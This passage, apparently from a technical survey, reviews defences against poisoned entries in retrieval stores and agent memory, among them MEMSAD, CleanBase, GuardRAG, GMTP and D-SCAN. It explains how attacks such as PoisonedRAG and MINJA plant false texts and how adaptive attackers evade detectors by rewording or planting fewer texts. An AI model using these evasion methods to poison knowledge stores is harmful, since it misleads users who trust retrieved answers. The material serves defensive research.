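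Gowda gives conflicting figures for how well rewording hides poisoned entries from MEMSAD. In one test, 80 percent of MINJA's entries and all of the other two attacks' entries escaped detection after rewording. In another, MEMSAD still caught 80 percent of MINJA's reworded entries, down from 100 percent, and every reworded AgentPoison entry, this time with triggered questions. The results would agree if the first test also counted entries that MEMSAD had missed before the rewording. Rewording would then have let another 20 percent of MINJA's entries escape in both tests. But a plot in the paper shows that MEMSAD caught all the original entries and that most of the reworded ones fell below the threshold, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

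### What the perfect score rests on

The combined detector rejects an entry if the watermark check, MEMSAD or the fixed questions flag it. It caught everything with no false positives, but the watermark check alone did too.

A watermark is a slight statistical pattern that the defender's software puts into every legitimate entry as it writes it. The software divides characters or words into a favoured group and a remainder, and picks the favoured ones more often than chance would. To check an entry, it counts the favoured items *g* among all *n* and computes

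$$z=\frac{g-pn}{\sqrt{p(1-p)n}}$$

where *p* is the share expected in ordinary text. With *p* = 0.5, an entry with 60 favoured items out of 100 has *z* = 2. Gowda rejects entries below 1.5. In this simple model, about 7 percent of unmarked texts would pass by luck, so a larger test would probably show some misses.

The watermark is a provenance label hidden in an entry's wording, which shows that the entry came through the defender's software. It can exclude outsiders' entries only if every legitimate write goes through that software and nothing else can apply the mark. MINJA gets the agent itself to write the false entry, so if the software marks whatever the agent saves, it will mark that entry too.

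The perfect score for MINJA depends on the watermark, which requires control over every write. MEMSAD caught 40 percent of MINJA's entries and the fixed questions caught 7 percent, so together they could have caught at most 47 percent. Gowda acknowledges that automatic storage bypasses the watermark and credits MEMSAD with the perfect score, but that explanation does not fit these measurements.

### Useful entries also lie close to questions

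The dentist note in the worked example shows why better calibration cannot fully solve the problem. People store entries to find them later, so the most useful ones lie close to the questions users ask. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (2025) describes the same problem in document stores, where a classifier that relies on embeddings alone may confuse planted documents with relevant clean ones because both lie near the question. If the threshold is low, the system rejects the notes its users need most, but if it is high, the system accepts planted entries that are about as relevant as good ones.

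MEMSAD's false positive rate depended heavily on the questions used to set the threshold. When the questions matched the subject of the store, the rate was 9 to 14 percent in this test, compared with zero in the main one. It rose to 37 percent when only half of them matched, and to 95 percent with random questions. Good entries have little in common with random questions, so the resulting threshold was probably too low for real questions. Changing the questions did not affect how well MEMSAD ranked MINJA's entries above good ones, so the ranking may still help a reviewer decide what to read first. But when a user starts a new project, the questions change suddenly, and MEMSAD could flag all the first notes on that project.

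A detector can avoid this difficulty by removing what the relevant entries have in common and examining what remains. *RAGSentinel* (2026) measures how each retrieved document shifts an encoder's internal representation of the question, then removes the part of the shift that reflects the topic. In an example with ten retrieved documents, the eight clean ones cluster together and the two planted ones lie outside the cluster. The method assumes that most of the retrieved documents are clean, which was not true in the main PoisonedRAG experiment.

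### How the subject of the store changes what looks abnormal

An entry is unusual only in comparison with the rest of the store. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, planted documents about subjects such as bypassing a login in two stores. One held 67,941 questions and answers from a computer security forum, the other 96,561 Wikipedia articles. Thornton scored detectors by F1, which combines the precision of the flags *P* with the detection rate *D*:

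$$F_1=\frac{2PD}{P+D}$$

A perfect detector scores 1. The table gives the best result of three detectors in each store.

| Signal | Wikipedia | Security forum |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the centre of the store | 0.182 | 0.014 |
| Rare words | 0.400 | 0.010 |
| Retrieval mainly for sensitive questions | 0.632 | 0.171 |

If the distance score caught every planted document, an F1 of 0.182 would mean that one flag in ten was correct, and an F1 of 0.014 would mean about one in 140. Words such as "bypass" and "injection" are rare in an encyclopedia but common on a security forum, where honest users often discuss attacks. A detector tuned on Wikipedia could therefore fail in the kind of store where planted security advice would do the most harm.

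The third signal is the share of a document's retrievals that come from questions the defender considers sensitive. It held up best across the two stores, but it only works once people have asked enough questions. When Thornton limited the false positive rate to 0.01 percent, the signal caught 67 percent of planted documents in the Wikipedia store and 17 percent in the forum store.

Thornton describes the detection results as exploratory, and some of them are hard to reconcile. In a further test on 2,000 Wikipedia articles, the planted documents also came up for 92 to 100 percent of harmless questions, so they should not stand out as documents retrieved mainly for sensitive ones. The comparison is still a good reason to test a detector on the store it is meant to protect.

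Thornton mainly recommends combining embeddings with keyword matching in the search. Each attack needed two planted documents to appear together in the search results. Both appeared in 38 percent of 50 attacks when the search used embeddings alone, and in none when it also used keyword matching. But when the attacks also targeted the keyword score, both documents appeared in all 25 trials, though these trials used a smaller store.

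A defender can also compare entries only with others on the same subject. Habler (2026), in *Adversarial Hubness Detector*, describes a scanner for hubs, which are entries that the search returns for an unusually large number of questions. It runs sample questions, counts how often each entry comes up, and measures how far that count *h* lies from the median:

$$z=\frac{h-\mathrm{median}(h)}{1.4826\cdot\mathrm{MAD}}$$

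MAD is the median distance of the counts from their median, and the constant puts it on the same scale as a standard deviation. A few extreme planted entries can inflate the mean and standard deviation, but they barely affect medians.

An entry that comes up for 30 sample questions may look normal in a company's whole store, where popular pages come up as often, but it would stand out among payroll entries that typically come up for three. Habler found that scanning one subject at a time caught all the targeted attacks that had escaped a scan of the whole store. Scanning by subject requires reliable subject labels and enough entries on each subject to establish what is normal. A planted entry that answers a single question would not come up often enough to count as a hub.

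## Finding groups of entries that are too similar

An attacker who targets a single question often plants several entries for it, so that most of the texts the search returns repeat the false answer. Each entry may look ordinary on its own and be retrieved too rarely to count as a hub, but the entries may resemble one another far more than genuine texts on the same subject do. A detector can look for such groups in the whole store or among the entries retrieved for one question.

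### Why texts planted for one question resemble one another

Texts planted for the same question tend to be similar because they share that question and a false answer, and often come from the same writer. In the PoisonedRAG attack, one language model writes all the texts for a question. Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TrustRAG*, attribute much of the similarity to this shared origin, and *SeCon-RAG* (2025) points to shared phrasing and templates. In MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web passages, Kim, Lee and Koo (2025) found an average cosine similarity of 0.976 among planted passages and 0.309 among good ones, as reported in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*.

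The need to be retrieved also pushes planted texts together, but only if they lie very close to the question. If two entries both have cosine similarity *s* to the question, the angle between them is at most twice the angle between either one and the question. Their similarity to each other is therefore at least

$$2s^2-1$$

With *s* = 0.9, the two entries have a similarity of at least 0.62. With *s* = 0.7, the minimum is about zero, so the entries could be unrelated apart from their closeness to the question. Xian and colleagues found that good documents retrieved with the Contriever encoder had an average similarity to the question of only 0.34, so a planted entry can often outrank them without being very close to the question. Attackers who know that a detector compares entries can therefore make their texts less alike.

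### The three steps of CleanBase

*CleanBase* describes an audit of the whole knowledge store that runs before anyone uses the store. The audit needs only the entries and an encoder, which can differ from the one used for search.

1. It embeds every entry and draws an edge between two entries if either is among the other's *k* = 10 most similar entries. Each edge carries the cosine similarity of the pair.
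2. It takes a random half of the edges, computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their similarities, and removes every edge in the graph that does not exceed the threshold τ = μ + zσ, with *z* = 2.5.
3. It searches the remaining graph for cliques, which are groups of at least three entries in which every entry has an edge to every other. It flags all the entries in them.

Every clique of three or more entries contains a triangle, so the third step flags an entry exactly when two of its remaining neighbours are also neighbours of each other.

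An invented example uses six entries from a larger store. A, B and C are planted texts that name a false chief executive. D is a true passage about the chief executive, and E and F are two versions of a press release about a new office. If the edges in the store have a mean similarity of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.08, the threshold is 0.60 + 2.5 × 0.08 = 0.80.

| Pair | Similarity | Edge after step 2 |
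|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.95 | Kept |
| A and C | 0.93 | Kept |
| B and C | 0.94 | Kept |
| A and D | 0.82 | Kept |
| B and D, C and D | 0.77 | Removed |
| E and F | 0.97 | Kept |
| All other pairs | Below 0.70 | Removed |

A, B and C form a triangle, so CleanBase flags them. The true passage D keeps only its edge to A, so it stays in the store. E and F are the most similar pair, but they also stay because there are only two of them. CleanBase would flag all three versions of the press release if the company published a third, but it would flag neither A nor B if the attacker had planted only those two.

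### Error rates in six stores

The researchers tested CleanBase on six document collections, from 5,183 scientific texts to 5.4 million Wikipedia passages, and against nine attacks. Five plant explicit instructions to the model, and the other four are designed for RAG systems. Two of those four are versions of PoisonedRAG, which differ in whether the attacker can inspect the encoder used for search (white-box) or not (black-box). GASLITEing shapes texts to lie close to many questions, and Phantom plants texts that take effect when a question contains a trigger.

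| Attack | Average miss rate | Range across the six stores |
|---|---|---|
| Five attacks with explicit instructions | 0.0–2.0% | 0.0–6.2% |
| GASLITEing | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 5.7% | 0.0–13.0% |
| Phantom | 16.5% | 0.4–34.4% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 34.2% | 0.2–72.6% |

The average false positive rate was about 1.9 percent. In the Natural Questions store it was 1.8 percent, which still means that roughly 48,000 good documents were wrongly flagged.

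The averages combine very different results from different stores. In the Natural Questions store, CleanBase missed 72.6 percent of the white-box PoisonedRAG texts, and removing the flagged documents lowered the attack success rate only from 91 to 73 percent. In the same store, it missed 9.6 percent of the black-box texts, and the attack success rate fell from 88 to 12 percent. The white-box attack adjusts each text separately to match the question, which *CleanBase* suggests makes the texts less similar.

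The researchers also derive upper limits on both error rates. Let *p* be the probability that two texts planted for the same question are similar enough to keep their edge. A planted text and two particular partners form a triangle only if all three edges survive. If the edges are independent, as the proof assumes, this has probability *p*³. Leaving out a further factor for whether the texts appear in each other's lists of neighbours, the limit is

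$$\text{miss rate}\le 1-p^3$$

The miss rate is at most 6 percent for *p* = 0.98, 27 percent for *p* = 0.9 and 88 percent for *p* = 0.5. It can be much lower, because with five planted texts, each one could belong to six triangles. Still, the formula shows why an attacker gains a lot from making the texts modestly less similar.

The limit on false positives is less useful. One of its terms is

$$\binom{N}{k}\,p_b^{\,k}$$

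where *N* is the number of other entries in the store and *p_b* is the probability that two unrelated entries exceed the threshold. For the 2.68 million documents of Natural Questions and *k* = 10, this term alone is greater than 1 unless *p_b* is below about two in a million. A limit greater than 1 on a rate gives no information. The true *p_b* may well be that small, since the threshold comes from the similarities of nearest neighbours, but the measured false positive rates are better evidence than the theorem.

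### The edge threshold and the choice of encoder

Without the second step, CleanBase keeps all the edges and flags almost every clean entry. Its false positive rate rose to 99.5 percent in the Natural Questions store and 99.7 percent in FiQA, a store of 57,638 financial texts. Nearly every entry has two close neighbours that are also neighbours of each other, so a triangle is informative only if its edges are unusually strong.

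Limiting the first step to nearest neighbours also matters. Comparing all pairs instead left 2.34 billion edges in the Natural Questions graph, too many to search for cliques. In FiQA, the search finished but wrongly flagged about 26 percent of good documents, even with a stricter threshold of *z* = 6.

The miss rate depends heavily on the encoder that CleanBase uses for the comparison. The researchers tried three on black-box PoisonedRAG:

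| Encoder | Miss rate, Natural Questions | Miss rate, FiQA |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever-msmarco | 9.6% | 4.4% |
| Contriever | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| ANCE | 92.6% | 25.8% |

Contriever-msmarco, the default in the main tests, is Contriever trained further on MS MARCO. It did best in one store but not in the other. False positive rates stayed at or below 3 percent with all three encoders, so an operator who chose ANCE would see few false alarms and might not notice that the audit was missing almost everything. The operator could check for this by planting harmless test entries and counting how many the audit flags.

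Changing the similarity measure had a comparable effect. Replacing cosine similarity with the dot product, which also depends on the length of the embeddings, raised the miss rate in the Natural Questions store from 9.6 to 91.4 percent.

### Attackers who know about the audit

The researchers tested two kinds of adaptive attacker. The black-box attacker knows how CleanBase works but not its settings, and rewords the planted texts so they differ more from one another. The white-box attacker knows the settings and both encoders, and makes the texts less alike while keeping each close to the question. The attack success rates are averages over the six stores.

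| Attacker | Success of the original attack, no defence | Success of the adapted attack, no defence | Success of the adapted attack, with CleanBase | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | 52.7% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 20.3% |
| White-box | 48.8% | 38.7% | 37.3% | 96.1% |

*CleanBase* argues that making planted texts less alike to evade detection also makes them succeed less often. The black-box results support this. CleanBase still found four-fifths of the planted texts after they were reworded, and the attack succeeded less than half as often as it did without the defence.

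Adapting the attack to evade CleanBase lowers the white-box attacker's success rate by about a fifth, from 48.8 to 38.7 percent. CleanBase then lowers it by another 1.4 percentage points. In three stores CleanBase missed every planted text. In one of these, built from the fact-checking collection FEVER, the adapted attack without any defence in place worked slightly better than the original, at 20 percent against 17. CleanBase may therefore deter some attackers, but it offers almost no protection against one who has prepared for it this thoroughly.

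This attacker needs to know a lot. In the test, search and audit used the same public encoder. An operator could audit with a different encoder and keep it secret, and texts that score as dissimilar with the first might still score as similar with the second. Encoders differ so much that it is hard to predict how well this would work.

An attacker can also plant fewer texts. Two texts cannot form a triangle unless a good document is very close to both. In FiQA, planting two texts per question instead of five lowered the success rate of black-box PoisonedRAG from 42 to 29 percent, and CleanBase did not lower it further. Zhang and colleagues found that an attack can work with a single text per question.

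### Clustering only the retrieved entries

Three other methods look for groups at read time, among the entries the search has just returned. These entries all concern the same subject, so even the good ones are more alike than entries picked at random from the store.

**TrustRAG** first runs K-means, an algorithm that divides points into a fixed number of clusters so that each point lies near the centre of its cluster. Zhou and colleagues use two clusters and expect the planted texts to fill one of them. Before removing a cluster, they measure how many words its texts share in the same order. Low overlap suggests that the cluster mixes planted and good texts, so the method keeps it. In a second stage, a language model examines the remaining texts.

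The clustering stage alone worked better when attackers planted more texts. At higher rates of poisoning, it reduced the attack's success rate from over 90 percent to between 2 and 19 percent. When an attacker planted only one text per question, the attack still succeeded for 47 to 50 percent of questions across three collections, compared with 70 to 81 percent without a defence. Clustering does little in these cases, as expected, because Zhou and colleagues designed it to leave single planted texts for the language model.

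K-means also seems to fail when all the retrieved texts are identical, because it has nothing to divide. *CleanBase* tested TrustRAG against nine attacks, the simplest of which repeats a fixed sentence for each question. In five of the six stores, 87 to 100 percent of the documents left after filtering this attack were planted. In the sixth, where about one in five retrieved documents was good, TrustRAG removed all the planted ones. Against the other attacks, it removed nearly all the planted documents but also discarded many useful ones.

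**RAGDefender**, the method of Kim and colleagues, first estimates how many of the retrieved entries are planted and then decides which ones. For questions that a single document can answer, it divides the entries into two clusters by repeatedly merging the most similar groups. It then picks the five most characteristic words in the retrieved texts. If more than half of the entries contain at least three of these words, it assumes the larger cluster is planted. Otherwise, it assumes the smaller one is. The size of that cluster is the estimate *n*. For questions that require several documents, it instead counts the entries whose similarity to the others is above average.

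To choose the entries, RAGDefender takes the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 most similar pairs, or one pair if *n* is 1, and gives each entry *i* the score

$$f_i=\sum_{j}\cos(e_i,e_j)^2$$

where the sum covers the selected pairs that include *i*. It removes the *n* entries with the highest scores. If three of five retrieved entries are planted and have a similarity of 0.95 to one another, the three selected pairs are those between them. Each planted entry then scores 2 × 0.95², or about 1.8, and the good entries score zero.

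On Natural Questions, with four planted passages for every good one, RAGDefender lowered the attack success rate from 89 to 2 percent with Google's Gemini as the answering model. It found 94 percent of the 20 planted passages per question, or 18.8, but estimated their number at 21.4 on average. Removing 21.4 passages therefore also removes two or three of the five good ones. The clustering rule removes at least one entry even from clean search results, because neither of its two clusters can be empty. Kim and colleagues report that this lowered accuracy by at most 2 percentage points when there was no attack, partly because only one of the five good passages in their tests contained the answer.

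RAGDefender also protected some systems less well than others. Kim and colleagues added it to three published RAG designs and tested them with six planted passages for every good one. Average attack success fell from 64 to 13 percent in Self-RAG, but only from 90 to 62 percent in BlendedRAG.

**GuardRAG** tries to avoid removing entries when there is no suspicious group. Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, retrieve ten entries instead of the usual five and discard near-duplicates, keeping the highest-ranked copy. They then measure the distance from each entry to its nearest neighbour, sort these distances, and find the largest gap between two consecutive values. The midpoint of the gap becomes the threshold for merging entries into clusters. If it exceeds 0.702, a limit set from clean search results, the method forms no clusters. Otherwise, every cluster *C* with at least three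 entries gets the score

$$S(C)=\frac{\cos(q,\mu_C)\cdot\log(|C|+1)}{\sigma_C+\epsilon}$$

Here μ_C is the centre of the cluster, σ_C is the average distance of its entries from that centre, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A large, tight cluster close to the question *q* scores highest, and GuardRAG removes it.

In one example, the question is what title a football statistics organisation gave Kasper Schmeichel's father in 1992. The correct answer is "World's Best Goalkeeper", but five planted texts give it as "World's Best Defender". The planted texts are at distances of 0.32 to 0.36 from their nearest neighbours, while the other five entries are at least 0.61 from theirs. The threshold is 0.49, so the planted texts form their own cluster, which GuardRAG removes.

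Jiao and colleagues checked how often planted texts group together in this way across 900 combinations of a question and an attack. In 862 of them (96 percent), all the retrieved planted texts fell into one cluster. The lowest share was 82 percent, for white-box PoisonedRAG on MS MARCO. With five planted texts per question, in every combination of attack and collection, GuardRAG removed at least 87 percent of the planted texts and at most 10 percent of the good ones.

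A cluster can contain good texts as well as planted ones. Another example uses the question of which county Macungie, Pennsylvania, is in. Five planted texts give the wrong county and four good ones give the right one. The threshold was 0.697, just under the limit, and all nine texts fell into one cluster. GuardRAG removed them and left only an advertisement for rental flats. The model still answered correctly, presumably from what it had learned in training, but it would not have learned the answers to questions about a company's internal documents.

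### Adaptive tests at read time

Kim and colleagues and Jiao and colleagues also tested attackers who tried to make their texts less alike.

| Method and attack | Attack success without the method | With the method |
|---|---|---|
| RAGDefender, texts less similar to one another | 97% | 15% |
| RAGDefender, several groups with different false answers | 99% | 18% |
| GuardRAG, texts divided into two groups | 76% | 6% |
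| GuardRAG, attacker uses feedback from the defence | 77% | 23% |

These results look much better than CleanBase's against its white-box attacker, but CleanBase faced a stronger attack, which directly minimised the similarity that the audit measures. Jiao and colleagues' strongest attacker chose five texts from 15 candidates, which allows less adjustment. In the test with two groups, GuardRAG removed 99 percent of the planted texts even though it only ever removes one cluster, so the groups must almost always have merged into one cluster. Kim and colleagues leave stronger adaptive attacks to future work. They also found that RAGDefender can become inconsistent when the search returns more than ten entries.

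### Single entries and honest copies

None of the four methods works when an attacker plants only one text, because there is no other planted text for it to resemble. CleanBase and GuardRAG also do not flag groups of two. Group checks are therefore a poor fit for many hallucinated entries, since a model may record a mistaken fact only once. They may be more useful for agents that copy a poisoned memory into later session notes, as Yang and colleagues observed, because the copies could form a detectable group after the first entry was missed.

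Honest entries can form groups for the same reasons that planted ones do. News sites reprint agency reports, companies publish revised manuals, and several good sources may answer a question in similar words. Jiao and colleagues tested how GuardRAG handles such groups by adding correct passages to clean search results. Accuracy stayed at 90 percent when they added near-identical copies, because GuardRAG kept one copy of each. Correct passages in different words were not similar enough to count as duplicates but still formed tight clusters. GuardRAG then removed 35.6 percent of the good documents, and accuracy fell to 72 percent.

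Agent memory is likely to contain many such groups. If an agent notes after each of three trips that the user prefers a window seat, the notes agree, share most of their wording and lie close to the question they help answer. A group check could flag them as a coordinated attack.

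## Using a language model's reaction to an entry as a signal

A group check cannot find a text that an attacker plants on its own, but the text can do harm only after a language model reads it. A defender can therefore measure how predictable the wording is to the model, what happens inside the model as it reads, and how its answer changes when the entry is removed.

### Perplexity, a measure of surprising wording

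Given the start of a text, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. Perplexity combines the probabilities of the words that actually follow. For a text of *n* words, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\!\left(-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

Suppose a language model assigns the four words of an entry probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. On average, the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between three equally likely words. If two strange words with probabilities of 0.0001 each replace the middle ones, the perplexity rises to about 141. A perplexity filter rejects entries whose perplexity is above a set threshold.

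Such a filter works well against crude attacks. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* reports a test with GPT-2, a small language model, and a threshold of 200. The filter removed at least 99.6 percent of the retrieved texts from Phantom and a version of PoisonedRAG, two attacks that add odd strings of words to match the question. A third attack, Adversarial Decoding, uses a language model to choose words that match the question and also read naturally. The filter removed between 2 and 87 percent of its retrieved texts, depending on the store and the encoder.

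Fluent planted text passes a perplexity filter because perplexity depends on the wording, not on whether the claim is true. A hallucinated entry should pass even more easily, since a language model chose its words for being probable. Averaging also hides a few odd words in a long text. If 95 words of an entry have a probability of 0.25 and five have 0.0001, the perplexity is only 5.9, compared with 4 if all 100 words have a probability of 0.25.

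Good entries can also be hard for a language model to predict, such as the web addresses, server names and configuration values that agents store. When Gao and colleagues applied a pure perplexity filter to memory writes, attack success fell only from 62.6 to 58.6 percent, while accuracy on clean tasks fell from 94 to 61 percent.

### GMTP tests only the words that drive retrieval

GMTP (Gradient-based Masked Token Probability) looks for the tokens (words or parts of words) that make an entry match the question and tests how predictable they are, rather than averaging over the whole text. It takes four steps for each retrieved entry.

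1. It computes how strongly each token affects the similarity between the question *q* and the entry *d*. If *e_t* is the embedding of token *t*, and *E_Q* and *E_D* are the encoders for questions and entries, the effect is the length of a gradient:

$$g_t=\left\lVert\nabla_{e_t}\,\mathrm{Sim}\big(E_Q(q),E_D(d)\big)\right\rVert_2$$

2. It keeps the tokens with an above-average effect, up to a maximum of ten.
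3. It hides each of these in turn and asks BERT, a small model trained to fill gaps in text, how probable the original token is.
4. It averages the five lowest probabilities and removes the entry if the result is below a threshold. The threshold is a tenth of the average for 1,000 questions paired with relevant documents.

In the Natural Questions store, with the DPR encoder, relevant documents averaged 0.225, so the threshold was about 0.02. PoisonedRAG's texts averaged 0.0002, and good documents averaged between 0.18 and 0.29. With DPR and Contriever as encoders, GMTP removed between 96.7 and 100 percent of the retrieved planted texts across three stores and three attacks. One of these attacks was Adversarial Decoding, whose texts read naturally overall but still contain improbable words where they match the question. With Llama 2 as the answering model, PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural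 Questions fell from 80 to 3.5 percent.

The false positive rate was between 2 and 5 percent, but the filter sometimes harmed search results more than one would expect from that rate. On MS MARCO without any attack, GMTP caused a drop of about a quarter in a standard measure of how high relevant documents rank, with either encoder. The filter probably removes relevant documents more often than irrelevant ones, because the words that connect a document to a question are often names or rare terms, which are also hard to predict with BERT.

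An attacker can also use fewer optimised words. When each PoisonedRAG text contained only one, GMTP removed 50 to 70 percent of the ones the search returned. However, the search returned only 282 of 1,000 on Natural Questions, compared with 773 for the usual version. The black-box version of PoisonedRAG does not optimise words against the encoder. The GMTP paper reports no tests on such naturally written false texts and acknowledges that GMTP may have difficulty detecting them.

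### Activation patterns that depend on labelled attacks

Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token the model reads. Activations reflect the information the model has extracted from the text so far, so they might differ when the model is about to repeat a planted answer. In *RevPRAG*, Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024) trained a detector on this difference.

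RevPRAG records the activations for the last token of the input, which comes after the question and the retrieved entries. It collects them from all layers and passes them to a neural network that turns each recording into a short embedding. Training uses sets of three recordings: an anchor *a*, a second recording *p* of the same kind and a third recording *n* of the other kind. The two kinds are correct answers and answers that an attacker intended. The network learns to reduce

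$$L=\max\big(\mathrm{Dist}(a,p)-\mathrm{Dist}(a,n)+m,\;0\big)$$

The loss reaches zero once *a* is closer to *p* than to *n* by at least the margin *m*. To judge a new answer, RevPRAG finds the nearest of 100 labelled examples and copies its label.

In the main tests, RevPRAG caught 97.0 to 99.9 percent of poisoned answers and wrongly flagged 0.1 to 7.0 percent of correct ones. These tests covered five language models, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO. On HotpotQA, whose questions require information from more than one document, the detection rate stayed at 97 percent or more when only one of the five retrieved texts was planted. Spelling and grammar mistakes in clean texts changed the detection rate little, but they raised the false positive rate from 0.6 to 3.4 percent with GPT2-XL on Natural Questions.

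These rates are calculated over answers rather than entries. RevPRAG can warn that an answer is poisoned, but it does not identify the entry responsible. Its two classes also exclude failed attacks and ordinary mistakes, so the results do not show how it would treat an answer based on a hallucinated entry. Tan and colleagues propose handling new kinds of attack by collecting fresh examples and retraining the detector.

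CEG-RAG can flag individual texts. It reads the activations of a cross-encoder reranker, a model that takes a question and an entry together and scores how relevant the entry is. Many RAG systems already use one to reorder their search results. Moradi, Noughabi and colleagues (2026), in *Defending RAG Against Knowledge Poisoning Using Cross-Encoder Activation Signals*, trained their detector with multi-instance learning, a method for learning from groups of examples. In the usual form of this method, each group is labeled only by whether it contains a poisoned text, and the detector learns which texts are poisoned.

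On the same three question sets, CEG-RAG detected more than 85 percent of poisoned groups and located more than 88.4 percent of suspicious texts. It replaces those texts before the model answers, which reduced attack success by 88.74 percent on average. The abstract calls the false positive rate "very low" but gives no figure. The signal comes from the reranker, so an operator could use CEG-RAG with a commercial answering model whose weights are secret.

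### Looking for outliers without examples of attacks

Levi (2026), in *Towards Unsupervised Adversarial Document Detection in Retrieval Augmented Generation Systems*, tested whether a detector can work from clean examples alone. The defender first makes ten combinations of five valid documents on a subject and has a language model summarise each. For every summary, the defender records three things:

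- TokenSAR, a score for how uncertain the model was about its words
- an embedding of the summary
- the activations in the model's last layer.

The same measurements are then taken on a new combination to check whether it is an outlier. For embeddings and activations, the test uses the distance from the centre of the ten reference vectors. Levi used Grubbs' test. With these settings, the standard form of the test sets the limit at about 2.2 standard deviations above or below the mean.

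The experiment used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, 100 questions from HotpotQA and planted texts from PoisonedRAG. Levi replaced one, two or three of the five documents with planted ones. The test flagged 2,010 of the 2,496 combinations (80.5 percent). It missed the same number when the model answered the targeted question instead of writing a summary, so a defender may not need to know which question an attacker is targeting.

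TokenSAR flagged all 2,010 detected combinations, so in this experiment the other two measurements could only have added false alarms. The number of false alarms is unknown, because Levi left a proper measurement of false positives to future work. If the TokenSAR scores followed a normal distribution, about 7 percent of clean combinations would exceed the limit by chance. The rate for the distances could be higher, because the ten reference vectors determine the centre and so tend to lie closer to it than a new clean vector does.

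The method also needs enough trusted documents on each subject to form the reference against which new ones are compared. An operator who has these documents could screen new ones before anyone asks about them.

### Attention that collapses onto a few documents

Levi attributes the unusual TokenSAR scores to greater uncertainty in the model's output. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, found less uncertainty when a model answered questions from poisoned documents. The model's words had higher probabilities than in clean answers, and repeated attempts gave more similar results. A test for outliers in both directions can handle either pattern, but a rule that flags only uncertain answers would miss confident false ones.

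Their detector, D-SCAN, uses attention instead. Attention weights describe how much the model draws on each earlier token as it writes the next one. For each retrieved document *k*, D-SCAN adds up all the attention *S_k* that the document's tokens receive while the model writes the answer. It then divides by the document's length *L_k* in tokens:

$$A_k=\frac{S_k}{L_k}$$

Finally, it converts these values to shares *w_k* that add up to 1 and computes their entropy, a measure of how evenly the attention is spread:

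$$H=-\sum_k w_k\ln w_k,\qquad w_k=\frac{A_k}{\sum_i A_i}$$

If five documents each receive a share of 0.20, *H* is 1.61. If two planted documents receive 0.40 each and the other three receive 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, *H* falls to 1.26. D-SCAN feeds the entropy and similar statistics for single tokens into a linear classifier trained on labelled clean and poisoned examples.

Ren and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on three sets of questions that each take several documents to answer. In the poisoned cases, texts from PoisonedRAG replaced two of the five retrieved documents. The table gives the AUC, the ranking measure Gowda also used, where guessing scores 0.5.

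| Detector | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | Musique |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-SCAN, ten answers per question | 0.934 | 0.833 | 0.906 |
| D-SCAN, one answer | 0.874 | 0.801 | 0.881 |
| RevPRAG | 0.753 | 0.713 | 0.741 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, asked to judge the case without training | 0.854 | 0.788 | 0.850 |

D-SCAN did best, but prompting a small language model worked nearly as well and required neither labelled attacks nor access to the answering model. Qwen2.5-7B had a higher F1 than D-SCAN when D-SCAN was given only one answer per question. The larger Qwen models did not, and the 30-billion-parameter one scored little better than chance.

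RevPRAG did far worse in the new test than in its developers' tests. One difference is that the new test included attacks that failed to change the answer. The number of planted texts does not explain the gap, since RevPRAG had caught at least 97 percent of successful attacks on HotpotQA when two of the five texts were planted. Operators therefore have reason to test an activation detector on their own model and data before relying on it.

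D-SCAN also detected failed attacks, though it did better on successful ones. This is useful because a planted text that fails on one question may succeed on the next. Ren and colleagues say the attention shares can also identify the planted document, but they don't report how often this works.

They regard document-level attention as the dominant signal. The results support this on two of the question sets, but on HotpotQA removing the token-level features reduced performance more. Their choice of questions may also have made the attention signal more effective. When a question needs several documents and all of them are clean, a model would be expected to spread its attention across them. When one clean document is enough to answer the question, attention could concentrate on that document much as it would on a poisoned one.

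### Removing entries to see what changes

A more direct test is to remove an entry and ask the question again. Gao and colleagues define the influence of entry *i* as

$$\Delta_i=d(r,r_{-i})$$

where *r* is the answer from all the retrieved entries, *r₋ᵢ* is the answer without entry *i*, and *d* measures how different the two are. To see whether two entries work together, they also remove both and compute

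$$\Omega_{ij}=\Delta_i+\Delta_j-d(r,r_{-ij})$$

Suppose an agent retrieves three entries to find out which account supplier payments go to:

- A, planted: "Supplier payments have moved to the second account."
- B, planted: "The second account ends in 4417."
- C, true: "Supplier payments go to the account ending in 2090."

Let *d* be 0 if two answers name the same account and 1 otherwise. With all three entries, the model answers 4417. The second column below shows plausible answers after an entry is removed. The third column shows what would happen if A and B instead each listed 4417 as the account for payments.

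| Removed | Claim split over A and B | Claim repeated in A and B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2090, so Δ_A = 1 | 4417, so Δ_A = 0 |
| B | 2090, so Δ_B = 1 | 4417, so Δ_B = 0 |
| C | 4417, so Δ_C = 0 | 4417, so Δ_C = 0 |
| A and B | 2090, distance 1 | 2090, distance 1 |
| Ω for A and B | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |

When a false claim is split between two entries, the false answer depends on both, so removing either one restores the true answer. When both entries repeat the whole claim, either one is enough to produce the false answer, so the copies can be detected only by removing both together.

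A removal test finds the entries that an answer depends on, whether they are true or false. If C were true and the only entry on the subject, removing it would still change the answer, and Δ_C would be 1. The defender therefore needs other evidence that the answer is wrong.

Gao and colleagues knew which entries were false because they had planted them. In cases where the model had given the attacker's answer, they removed the planted material from the retrieved entries and ran the question again. The model returned to the clean answer in 95.7 percent of cases with a single false entry, 88.9 percent with a claim split over several entries, and 92.2 percent with an entry that takes effect only in a certain situation. These figures show that the planted entries caused most of the false answers and that removing them can undo the effect. They are not detection rates, because the test did not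 involve finding the entries.

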